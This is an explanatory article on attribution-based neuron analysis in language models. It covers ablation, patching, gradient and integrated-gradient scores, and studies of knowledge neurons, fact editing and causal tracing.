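# Attribution-based neuron analysis in language models and how reliably it locates concepts

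## What a neuron is and what an attribution score measures

Neuron attribution is a group of methods from interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. In a language model, a neuron's attribution score estimates how much it contributed to a chosen output, such as the model's preference for "Rome" after the words "The Colosseum is in". Researchers sort the neurons by score and keep the top ones. Often they then claim that these neurons hold the fact, grammatical rule or tendency under study, and they switch the neurons off or change them to see whether the behaviour disappears.

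The best-known early example of attribution-based neuron analysis, the 2021 work on "knowledge neurons", dealt with single facts in a small model called BERT. By late 2026 researchers were ranking neurons in models with billions of parameters, but they still disagreed about how far to trust the rankings. Much of the disagreement is about what the score measures, which depends on how a neuron is connected to the rest of the model.

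### From tokens to next-token scores

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Nearly all current models are transformers, which start by looking up a vector for each input token, called its embedding. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

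Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions; the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on, so that every position carries a running sum, the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

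$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e,$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a^{(i)}$ the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output. After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the final vector with one fixed vector per vocabulary token. Those dot products are the logits.

### The neuron

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. In the older design the block multiplied its input by a matrix, put each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplied by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with a third matrix that acts as a gate. They mostly did better, and Shazeer, having no explanation, credited "divine benevolence". One of them, SwiGLU, is now the design in Llama and many other models. For a single SwiGLU neuron, Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers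 from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation as

$$n(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the residual stream after a rescaling step (layer normalisation), and $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ are two weight vectors that training has fixed. The neuron then adds $n(x)\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. The direction $w_{\text{out}}$, the neuron's output vector, is the same for every prompt. Only the multiplier $n(x)$ changes. The output of the whole block is the sum of these terms over all its neurons, which is simply what multiplying by the last matrix (the "down projection") amounts to.

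If the gate product is 3 and the input product is 2, Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector. If the input product is −2 instead, the neuron subtracts the same amount. A "strongly active" neuron can therefore push in either of two opposite directions. The sign also has no meaning on its own, because flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze point out.

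Part of the added vector's effect on the logits can be calculated directly. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) splits a neuron's effect on a token into a static part, the dot product of the output vector with the token's own vector, and a dynamic part, the activation. If the dot product is 0.2 and the activation is 5, the logit rises by 1 and the token's weight in the softmax grows by a factor of about 2.7, ignoring the final normalisation. The same dot products show which tokens a neuron promotes. For one output vector in GPT-2, the tokens ranked near the top included drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers and sushi. Annotators could tie 37% of the top tokens of sampled GPT-2 output vectors to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. The output vectors are therefore partly interpretable,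 though most of their top tokens were not tied to any concept.

This calculation covers only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. A neuron in layer 10 adds its vector to the residual stream, which 22 later layers take as input, and most of its influence on the logits may pass through those layers. An attribution score has to estimate the total of the direct and indirect effects.

### Readable, used, stored

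A competent model continues the unfinished sentence "The secretaries near the cars" with "have", not "has". If a neuron activates strongly whenever the subject is plural, a researcher might say that it "represents" number, but "represents" can refer to three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the subject's number is *readable* from the neuron. To test this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label (here singular or plural) from activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, stresses that this finding is correlational, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

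The claim that the model *uses* the neuron for agreement is causal, so supporting it requires an intervention. Lasri and colleagues (2022) confirmed that grammatical number could be read from BERT's internal vectors, then erased it at different layers and measured the effect on agreement accuracy. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of such work, treats probing as an upper bound on the information a model could use. Harding (2023) draws a similar distinction in philosophy, requiring of a representation that the activations carry the information and that the system uses it for the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses these criteria.

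The claim that a neuron stores information is about its weights, which stay the same from one sentence to the next, whereas its activation is specific to one token in one sentence. A neuron could store the agreement rule or part of it, but not the fact that "secretaries" is plural here, which comes from the prompt. Such a neuron would have reading weights that respond to a plural subject and an output vector that raises "have" relative to "has". Switching the neuron off and seeing agreement fail does not establish storage, because the neuron may only pass along a result that earlier components computed. To establish it, a researcher has to change the neuron's weights and show that agreement changes across many sentences, that other abilities survive, and that equal changes elsewhere do not work as well. Ideally, the test would use a model in which someone had already put the information in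 known weights.

In practice, there is a wide gap between the information that can be read from a model's activations and the information the model uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials on which a model had picked the wrong candidate answer, and trained a probe on the last layer's residual stream to predict the right one. On one task the probe's accuracy was 0.739, which is 37 times chance, so the right answer was often readable from the last layer even though the model gave a different one.

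*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a true/false probe on the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses activations as many rarely active features. It ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

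An intervention can also fail to remove the concept it targets. A common test deletes from the activations the single direction a probe uses to detect a concept. According to *Refit the Probe* (2026), this deletion does not remove the information the probe detected, so the measured effect cannot show whether the model depends on the concept. Checking for this problem requires training only one more probe, on the altered activations, to see whether it can still detect the concept.

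### Ablation and patching

The standard interventions on a neuron replace its activation on the prompt, $n$, with some other value, $n'$. The model then recomputes everything after the neuron, and the experimenter records the change in a chosen output $F$, which is $F(n) - F(n')$. In the agreement example, $F$ is usually the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has".

The methods differ only in the choice of $n'$. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset. Patching sets it to the activation on a contrasting prompt, here "The secretary near the cars". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. They generally prefer patching to both, partly because zeros and averages can push the model into states that never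 occur in normal use, and partly because the choice of contrasting prompt controls what is tested. Patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in" tests which components process the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence tests which ones represent the language. Patching does not detect components that respond the same way to both prompts, even if the model's output depends on them.

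The direction of the swap also matters. Putting contrast values into the normal run tests whether a neuron is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour breaks without its normal value. Putting normal values into the contrast run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If a component C fires when A *or* B does, corrupting only one of them does nothing, because the other still makes C fire. Only restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run shows that both matter. With an *and* gate, corrupting either one breaks C, while restoring only one does nothing. Real models contain rough versions of the *or* gate. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads make up for part of the lost effect, about 70% in one study.

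### Scores from gradients

Researchers use attribution scores to estimate the effect of ablating a neuron because measuring it directly for every neuron takes too much computation. Each exact test takes one forward pass, a full run of the model. By the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter model has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 altogether, and the largest model in the family has about 6.7 million. Many studies also treat the same neuron at different token positions as separate units, so a single ten-token prompt would take about 4.6 million runs on the smaller model. Testing every combination is infeasible, since a complete account of $n$ components would need $2^n$ runs, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution*.

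A backward pass, the calculation that training relies on, is far cheaper for this purpose. One such pass yields the gradient of $F$ with respect to every neuron at once, that is, the rate at which $F$ changes when that neuron's activation changes slightly. Multiplying the rate by the size of the intended change gives the estimate known as gradient times activation:

$$s = (n - n')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial n}.$$

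With $n' = 0$, the formula is the activation times the gradient. With $n'$ taken from a contrasting prompt, it is attribution patching, which misses some neurons that matter in real models. In both cases, the formula estimates $F$ at the replacement value by extending a tangent line from the current activation. The estimate is exact when $F$ is linear in the neuron over that range and can be badly off when $F$ is curved.

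Gradient times activation can understate or overstate an input's effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the score is too, although setting the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the opposite error with a unit that outputs 0 until its input passes 10. At an input of 10.1, the unit outputs 0.1, but gradient times activation credits the input with 10.1.

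### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to repair this by averaging the gradient along the way instead of taking it at the end point. For a function $F$ of several variables, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the integrated-gradients (IG) score of variable $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

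As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the variables move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ because, by the chain rule, the integrands sum to the rate at which $F$ changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. This property is known as completeness, but "sum-to-total" is a clearer name because "completeness" means something else in work on circuits.

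In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over a number of steps, each of which requires a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking that the scores sum to the expected total. RelP needs only one backward pass because it treats the model's nonlinear steps as locally linear.

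Integrated gradients (IG) was designed for a network's inputs, such as pixels or word vectors. Arora, Wu and colleagues list three ways to apply it to neurons inside the network. "Conductance" moves the model's inputs in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values, recomputes each neuron's activation along the way, and multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation over that step. "IG-inputs" uses the same path but multiplies the average gradient by the neuron's total change, which gives nearly the same result when the activation changes evenly across steps. "IG-activations" treats the neuron as an input and changes its activation directly. All three are called integrated gradients in the literature, but they can give different scores.

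### The baseline value

Each of these scores compares the neuron's activation with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the ranking. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.1 on the plural sentence and 4.9 on the singular one, and $F$ has a constant gradient of 1 with respect to that activation. The neuron scores 5.1 with a baseline of zero, which may put it near the top, and 0.2 with the singular sentence as the baseline. Both scores are correct, but they measure different effects. The first is how much the model's preference for "have" on this prompt depends on the neuron's output, much of which may be useful in any English sentence. The second is the neuron's contribution to the difference between plural and singular, which is small.

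For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys no signal, such as a black image. A neuron has no equally obvious baseline, since its resting level need not be zero. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that researchers choose one by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and add that several baselines may be best in some cases. Much of the work on language models uses a contrasting prompt as the baseline where one is available. Arora, Wu and colleagues do this for sentence pairs that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and use zero for unpaired text.

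### Two neurons that cover for each other

The smallest case in which the methods disagree has two neurons, with activations $a$ and $b$, and an output of $\min(1, a+b)$. Both activations are 1 and both baselines are 0. The case comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, who used it to show how saturation makes both gradients and single removals fail.

Suppose two neurons have activations $a = b = 1$ and the output is $\min(1, a + b)$. Because $a + b = 2$, a small change to either activation leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero and gradient times activation gives each neuron a score of 0. Removing either neuron by setting its activation to zero also changes nothing, since $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$. Removing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

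IG can also follow the joint path, where both activations equal $\alpha$ as it rises from 0 to 1. The output is $2\alpha$ until $\alpha$ reaches one half, then stays at 1. Each neuron's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5, so that is each neuron's score. The scores sum to 1, which equals the change in output. A crude calculation with ten steps can give each neuron 0.4, because it counts the gradient at the kink as zero. The scores then sum to 0.8 instead of 1, which reveals the error.

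If IG moves only $a$ while $b$ stays at 1, then $a + b$ never falls below 1, the gradient is zero all along the path, and the score is 0. This is no accident of the example. Hold every other neuron's normal input to the calculation fixed and write $g(t)$ for the output when the neuron's activation is set to $t$. Single-neuron IG is then

$$(n - n')\int_0^1 g'\big(n' + \alpha(n - n')\big)\,d\alpha = g(n) - g(n'),$$

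by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The right-hand side is the effect of setting the neuron to its baseline: zero ablation if the baseline is 0, mean ablation if it is the average, patching if it comes from another prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point in a remark on inputs that differ from the baseline in one variable only. Exact single-neuron IG therefore inherits every blind spot of one-at-a-time ablation, and it costs several backward passes per neuron where ablation takes one forward pass. When a study scores hundreds of thousands of neurons in only ten backward passes or so, it cannot be moving them one at a time. The neurons have to share paths in groups, and the scores are then joint-path scores within those groups.

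The joint path can also miss a neuron that the output depends on. For example, when the output is $\min(a, b)$, with $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and baselines of 0, removing either neuron reduces the output to zero. But $a$ is always smaller than $b$ along the straight line, so IG assigns the whole output to $a$ and nothing to $b$.

| Measurement | min(1, a+b) at a = 1, b = 1 | min(a, b) at a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
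| Gradient times activation | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| IG, joint path | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| IG, one neuron at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Change when one neuron goes to zero | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Change when both go to zero | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value, a rule from economics that averages each variable's effect over every order in which the variables could switch on, would give each neuron one half in the second function. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this function, call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The sum-to-total property does not determine how the total is split. The equal split in the first function also depends on using a straight line. A path that raises $a$ fully before changing $b$ gives $a$ a score of 1 and $b$ a score of 0.

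For $\min(1, a+b)$, the output is 1 in the normal run and after removing either neuron alone, so these results are equally consistent with a model in which neither neuron does anything. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) generalises the problem by working out which interactions between components go undetected when researchers patch one place at a time. For components with idealised linear connections, and hypotheses that are polynomials of degree three or less, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of the hypothesis space untested with two components and 71.4% with five.

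Kadu and colleagues' experiments on real models concern the outputs of attention blocks and heads, not neurons. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, patching two places together made the interaction they looked for more than ten times as visible, in mean square. A hidden interaction can still be small. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit that picks the right name to end a sentence, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They call that result exploratory because the comparison with control heads remained unresolved.

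## Knowledge neurons: locating single facts in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a language model expresses a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin" through a few MLP neurons, and that integrated gradients can find them. They worked with BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, instead of continuing a text. The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all, about a twelfth as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has.

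### From a fact to four neurons

The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset in which each fact has a subject (Ireland), a relation (capital) and an answer (Dublin). For each relation, experts wrote several sentence templates with a blank for the answer. After dropping relations with fewer than four templates, Dai and colleagues had 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts, or about nine wordings per fact.

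For each prompt, they computed an IG score for every neuron at the position of the blank, using the probability of the correct answer as the output and zero as the baseline. They approximated the integral with a sum over 20 steps, then kept every neuron that scored above one fifth of the prompt's highest score.

This coarse set was likely to include neurons that respond to a sentence's wording or grammar. Dai and colleagues reasoned that different wordings of one fact would share the neurons for the fact but not the others, so they kept only neurons that passed the cut-off on more than a set share of the fact's prompts. They started at 70%, or at least seven of nine prompts, and adjusted the share in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons was between two and five.

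The procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. The procedure more or less fixed this number in advance, so it doesn't show how many neurons store a fact. It could also have found about four neurons for a fact spread over 200.

The paraphrase filter removes neurons tied to one wording, but it keeps any neuron that scores highly on every prompt, whatever the fact. A comparison with prompts that express a different fact in the same way could identify such neurons, and the open-source repository *knowledge neurons*, an independent replication, lists this step among its plans. These neurons seem to have been rare in BERT, since two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23, so some of the neurons found for Dublin may serve capitals in general.

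### One neuron or a whole layer

The formula printed in Dai and colleagues' paper scales a single neuron from zero to its normal value while the rest of the model runs as usual. Taken literally, this is equivalent to zero ablation of one neuron at a time, but it takes more compute.

The reported running time rules out moving each neuron separately. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts, on Nvidia V100 chips. Moving every neuron separately would take 36,864 × 20 × 9, or about 6.6 million, gradient calculations. That is about 500,000 a second, far too many for that hardware. Moving all the neurons of a layer together takes 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160, or about 160 a second. Dai and colleagues must therefore have moved the neurons in large groups, presumably a layer at a time. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) had already described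 a similar shortcut, in which a whole layer's activations change as the model's input moves from its baseline to its actual value. It takes about as much computation as ordinary IG.

With the whole layer on the path, the score of neuron $i$ and the sum of the layer's scores are

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = n_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha n_1,\dots,\alpha n_{3072})}{\partial n_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{Attr}_i = P(n_1,\dots,n_{3072}) - P(0,\dots,0),$$

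where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. The scores divide up the change that would follow from zeroing the entire layer at the blank.

When either of two neurons in one layer can make up for the loss of the other, as in the $\min(1, a+b)$ example, the whole-layer version finds both and the printed formula misses them. But a high score then no longer guarantees that removing the neuron has any effect. If the two neurons are in different layers, the whole-layer version also misses both, because it varies one layer at a time and the neuron in the other layer compensates.

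### Suppressing, updating and erasing

When Dai and colleagues set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29.03% on average, and when they doubled the activations, it rose by 31.17%. These changes are relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the correct answer may well still rank first.

For comparison, they ran the same selection using each neuron's activation instead of its IG score. Suppressing the neurons selected this way lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. These neurons were strongly active on almost any text, including random sentences, and facts with different relations shared 1.92 of them on average. So IG picks neurons that affect the answer more than the most active ones do. This supports the claim that BERT uses the neurons IG picks, though a matched random control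 would have strengthened the evidence. The *knowledge neurons* repository replicates both interventions on another version of BERT, with similar results but slightly larger effects on unrelated facts.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. The average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on those that contained the subject but not necessarily the answer. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on "Our trip in Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland" and barely responded to a sentence that called Dublin an iconic destination. But in the control sentences the blank replaced a random word, so the difference in activation may partly reflect whether the missing word was a place name rather than whether the sentence expressed the fact.

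Two further experiments changed the weights, as a test of storage requires. To replace an answer, say Dublin, with another city, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from each neuron's output vector and added eight times the new one's:

$$w_{\text{out}} \leftarrow w_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{old}} + 8\,e_{\text{new}}.$$

They did this for ten facts per relation, changing about four neurons each time. The new answer came first in 34.4% of cases, and BERT's answer changed in 48.5%. Changing the same number of random neurons gave 0% and 4.7%.

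Random neurons are a weak control here. The edit makes the new answer more likely whenever the neuron is active, so it would work on any neuron that is active on this prompt and inactive on others, whether or not that neuron stored the old fact. A random neuron may fail only because it is barely active. A stricter test would compare the chosen neurons with others that are equally active on the prompt.

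In the erasing experiment, Dai and colleagues took four relations involving personal information, found the 20 neurons that came up most often for each, and set their output vectors to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the typical probability of the right answer, so higher is worse.

| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
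|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

The damage was selective, which is the paper's best evidence that the weights of these neurons matter for particular relations. "Erasing" is too strong a word, though, because the typical probability of the correct citizenship fell from about 1 in 28 to 1 in 38, and BERT already gave the correct birthplaces very low probabilities before the change.

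### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to a grammatical pattern rather than a fact. They tested the agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "Carl cures those horses" versus "Carl cures that horses", with sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. They used the same cut-offs as Dai and colleagues and put each of 283 determiner-noun combinations into 1,000 sentence contexts.

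One BERT neuron in layer 10 (counting from zero) passed the filter for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Another, in layer 9, passed for every combination with "these" or "those". Neither passed for combinations of the other grammatical number. The agreement neurons lay in the same top layers as the fact neurons and were about as consistent across prompts, so by the method's own measures, grammatical agreement is as well localised as facts are.

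Zeroing the layer-9 neuron made plural determiners less likely, including "two" and "several", which were not used in the search, and made most singular ones more likely. BERT evidently uses the neuron, but most of its choices stayed the same without it. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on these sentences and by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three related sets. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who found that the knowledge-neuron edit produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

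Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold not knowledge but "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in which words go together. The surviving answers show that the two neurons are not necessary for agreement. The neurons may still store information about it, since other neurons may hold the same information and the procedure deliberately kept the set small.

Niu and colleagues base part of their case that the plural neuron follows word frequencies, and not a rule of grammar, on the word "scattered". Suppressing the neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although the word is grammatical before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") and is only more common before plurals. This inference is weaker than it looks, because BERT's task is to guess the missing word, and "scattered" is a better guess when a plural noun follows. Even a neuron that carried only the information "this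 noun is plural" would be expected to raise the probability of "scattered".

They also tested whether an edited fact carries over to reversed and synonymous statements. They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer. After an edit that moved Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". It still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. The edits worked on the original statement in at least 96% of cases, but much less often on the reversed and reworded ones.

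Someone who had learned that Rome was Canada's capital would also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital, so these edits do not change what the model knows in the ordinary sense. They are less informative about where the original fact was stored. A model might store the association from Canada to Ottawa and the one from Ottawa to Canada in different neurons, so editing one would leave the other unchanged.

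*Darkness Visible* (2026) found a more direct problem when it repeated the attribution of Dai and colleagues on 20 factual prompts in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although prompts with the answers Paris, Berlin and Jupiter should give different lists if each fact had its own neurons. On average, 7.3 of a prompt's top 20 belonged to a group of 27 neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. According to the study, these 27 neurons control how the layer processes its input and store no facts. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points, because these neurons push the model towards function words such as "the".

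Three of the eight recurring neurons (1611, 2044 and 2910) are also among the five that Niu and colleagues found in GPT-2 for agreement with masculine pronouns. The method thus returns some of the same neurons for capitals, planets and the word "himself". *Darkness Visible* covers few prompts and only one layer, and does not show whether this also happens in BERT. The relations tested in BERT share few neurons, which suggests that it does not, or at least not to the same degree.

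### Several neuron sets for one fact

An answer can survive the loss of its best-scoring neurons because the model has backups. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, looked for them in GPT-2 and Llama 2. They call a collection of interchangeable neuron groups "degenerate knowledge neurons", after the biological term for different structures that can do the same job. If $B_1, \dots, B_s$ are the groups for one fact, the definition requires that

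$$P(\text{all groups active}) \approx P(\text{only } B_i \text{ active}) \gg P(\text{no group active}) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Any one of the groups is sufficient for the fact, so no single group is necessary. This is the same as the $\min(1, a+b)$ case, with groups of neurons in place of $a$ and $b$.

To find the groups, they clustered a fact's IG neurons by connection strength. The distance between two neurons in adjacent layers was one divided by the connecting weight, and for neurons in layers further apart it was the length of the shortest path. They kept clusters that stayed together over a wide range of distance thresholds and that gave the answer a high enough probability when active. This distance is only a rough guide, because a neuron can also affect a much later layer directly through the residual stream.

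In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.32% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. If the groups' effects added up, partial suppression would have lowered the probability by about half as much as full suppression, or 28%, so the groups are partly redundant. Groups formed by K-means, a standard clustering method, showed little redundancy, with drops of 34.42% under partial suppression and 38.86% under full suppression. In some cases, suppressing a group made the correct answer more likely.

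Redundancy of this kind weakens the argument from failed edits, because an edit to four neurons may hit one group and leave another that still produces the old answer. It is also a problem for the original method, which returns one short list of neurons per fact and does not indicate that there may be others. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) argues that some facts have no fixed set of neurons at all, because the neurons involved depend on how the question is worded. For such facts, the paraphrase filter would discard the neurons that each wording relies on.

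### Editing and erasing in newer models

Later tests used models with far more neurons. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* cites the computation needed for repeated forward and backward passes as one reason IG is hard to apply to them. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) present an editing method, FiNE (Fine-grained Neuron-level Knowledge Editing), that scores neurons without gradients, using only each neuron's direct effect on the answer's logit. The method selects the highest-scoring neurons for each token of the old answer, about 20 per fact, and leaves the last few layers unchanged. It then trains a vector to add to each selected neuron's output vector until the model gives the new answer.

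Pan and colleagues compared FiNE with the original knowledge-neuron edit, and also with a version of FiNE that used randomly chosen neurons. These are the results on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, in per cent:

| Method | New answer given | New answer when the subject has another name | Logical consequences correct | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.1 | 23.1 | 21.7 | – |
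| Knowledge-neuron edit | 17.1 | 18.1 | 14.9 | 82.6 |
| FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 22.4 | 90.5 |
| FiNE, random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 21.5 | 84.1 |

The knowledge-neuron edit did worse than no edit, also on GPT-J and Llama 2. Random neurons matched FiNE's perfect score on the main measure, and they reached 98.9% on Llama 2 and 85.6% on GPT-J. So with a well-trained edit vector, editing almost any neurons can make a model give a new answer, and a successful edit is poor evidence that the old answer was stored in those neurons.

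The choice of neurons does affect how well the edit generalises. When the prompt used another name for the subject, Llama 3 gave the new answer 10.6 percentage points more often with edits to FiNE's neurons than with edits to random ones, and GPT-J gave it 29.8 points more often. Neither model improved much on the logical consequences of the new fact, which is similar to Niu and colleagues' finding that edits failed on reversed statements.

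To edit the fact that the actress Pooja Hegde is a citizen of India, FiNE selected Llama 3 neurons whose output vectors promote tokens such as "India" and "Indian". Pan and colleagues take this as a sign of precise localisation, but the same neurons would help with any question whose answer is India. This suggests that the score finds neurons that promote the answer rather than neurons that encode the link between Hegde and India.

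Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, asked whether neurons are the right unit of analysis. A model trained on trillions of tokens has many more facts to represent than neurons, so facts must share neurons. On the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, they compared neurons found by a refined form of IG with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Zeroing the selected neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 45% on the smaller model and 43% on the larger, while zeroing SAE features of the same MLP activations lowered it by 73% and 78%.

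Features of the residual stream after the MLP block did better still, at about 85%, but the comparison is uneven because the residual stream also contains the output of the attention blocks and of every earlier layer. To remove a feature, the experimenters replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and errors in that reconstruction may have lowered the probability by themselves.

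They then turned to erasing private information. They invented 1,500 facts, such as social security numbers, worded each one six ways, and fine-tuned the models on them. For the neuron method, they zeroed the output vector of every selected neuron, as Dai and colleagues had done in BERT. For the feature method, they zeroed only the MLP weights that the selected features pointed to most strongly.

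After neuron-based erasure, the models failed to give the private fact about 65% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when the question was reworded. They also answered only about 20% of unrelated questions correctly. With feature-based erasure, the corresponding figures were roughly 80%, 70% and 70%. The neuron method did far more damage to unrelated knowledge here than in BERT, where erasing a relation raised the perplexity of the others by between 1% and 10%. Some of the features' advantage may come from zeroing only selected weights, which removes less than zeroing a whole output vector. A control that zeroed equally many weights at random would help separate this effect from the benefit of using features to choose the weights.

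## Whether a successful edit shows where a concept is stored

Dai and colleagues edited their knowledge neurons partly to support the claim that the neurons held facts. Many studies of other model components use the same argument. Researchers change the activations or weights at a chosen location, see the behaviour change as they hoped, and conclude that the concept is stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the general form of this argument and ask how much the edit supports the conclusion. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that a successful edit does not show whether editing another part of the model would have worked just as well.

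### Causal tracing and ROME

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced methods for locating and editing facts. The location method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The normal run gives "Seattle". The second run adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from giving that answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one internal vector to its value from the normal run, and the tracing effect is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle". Patching in this direction tests whether the restored vector is sufficient to recover the answer. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject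 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

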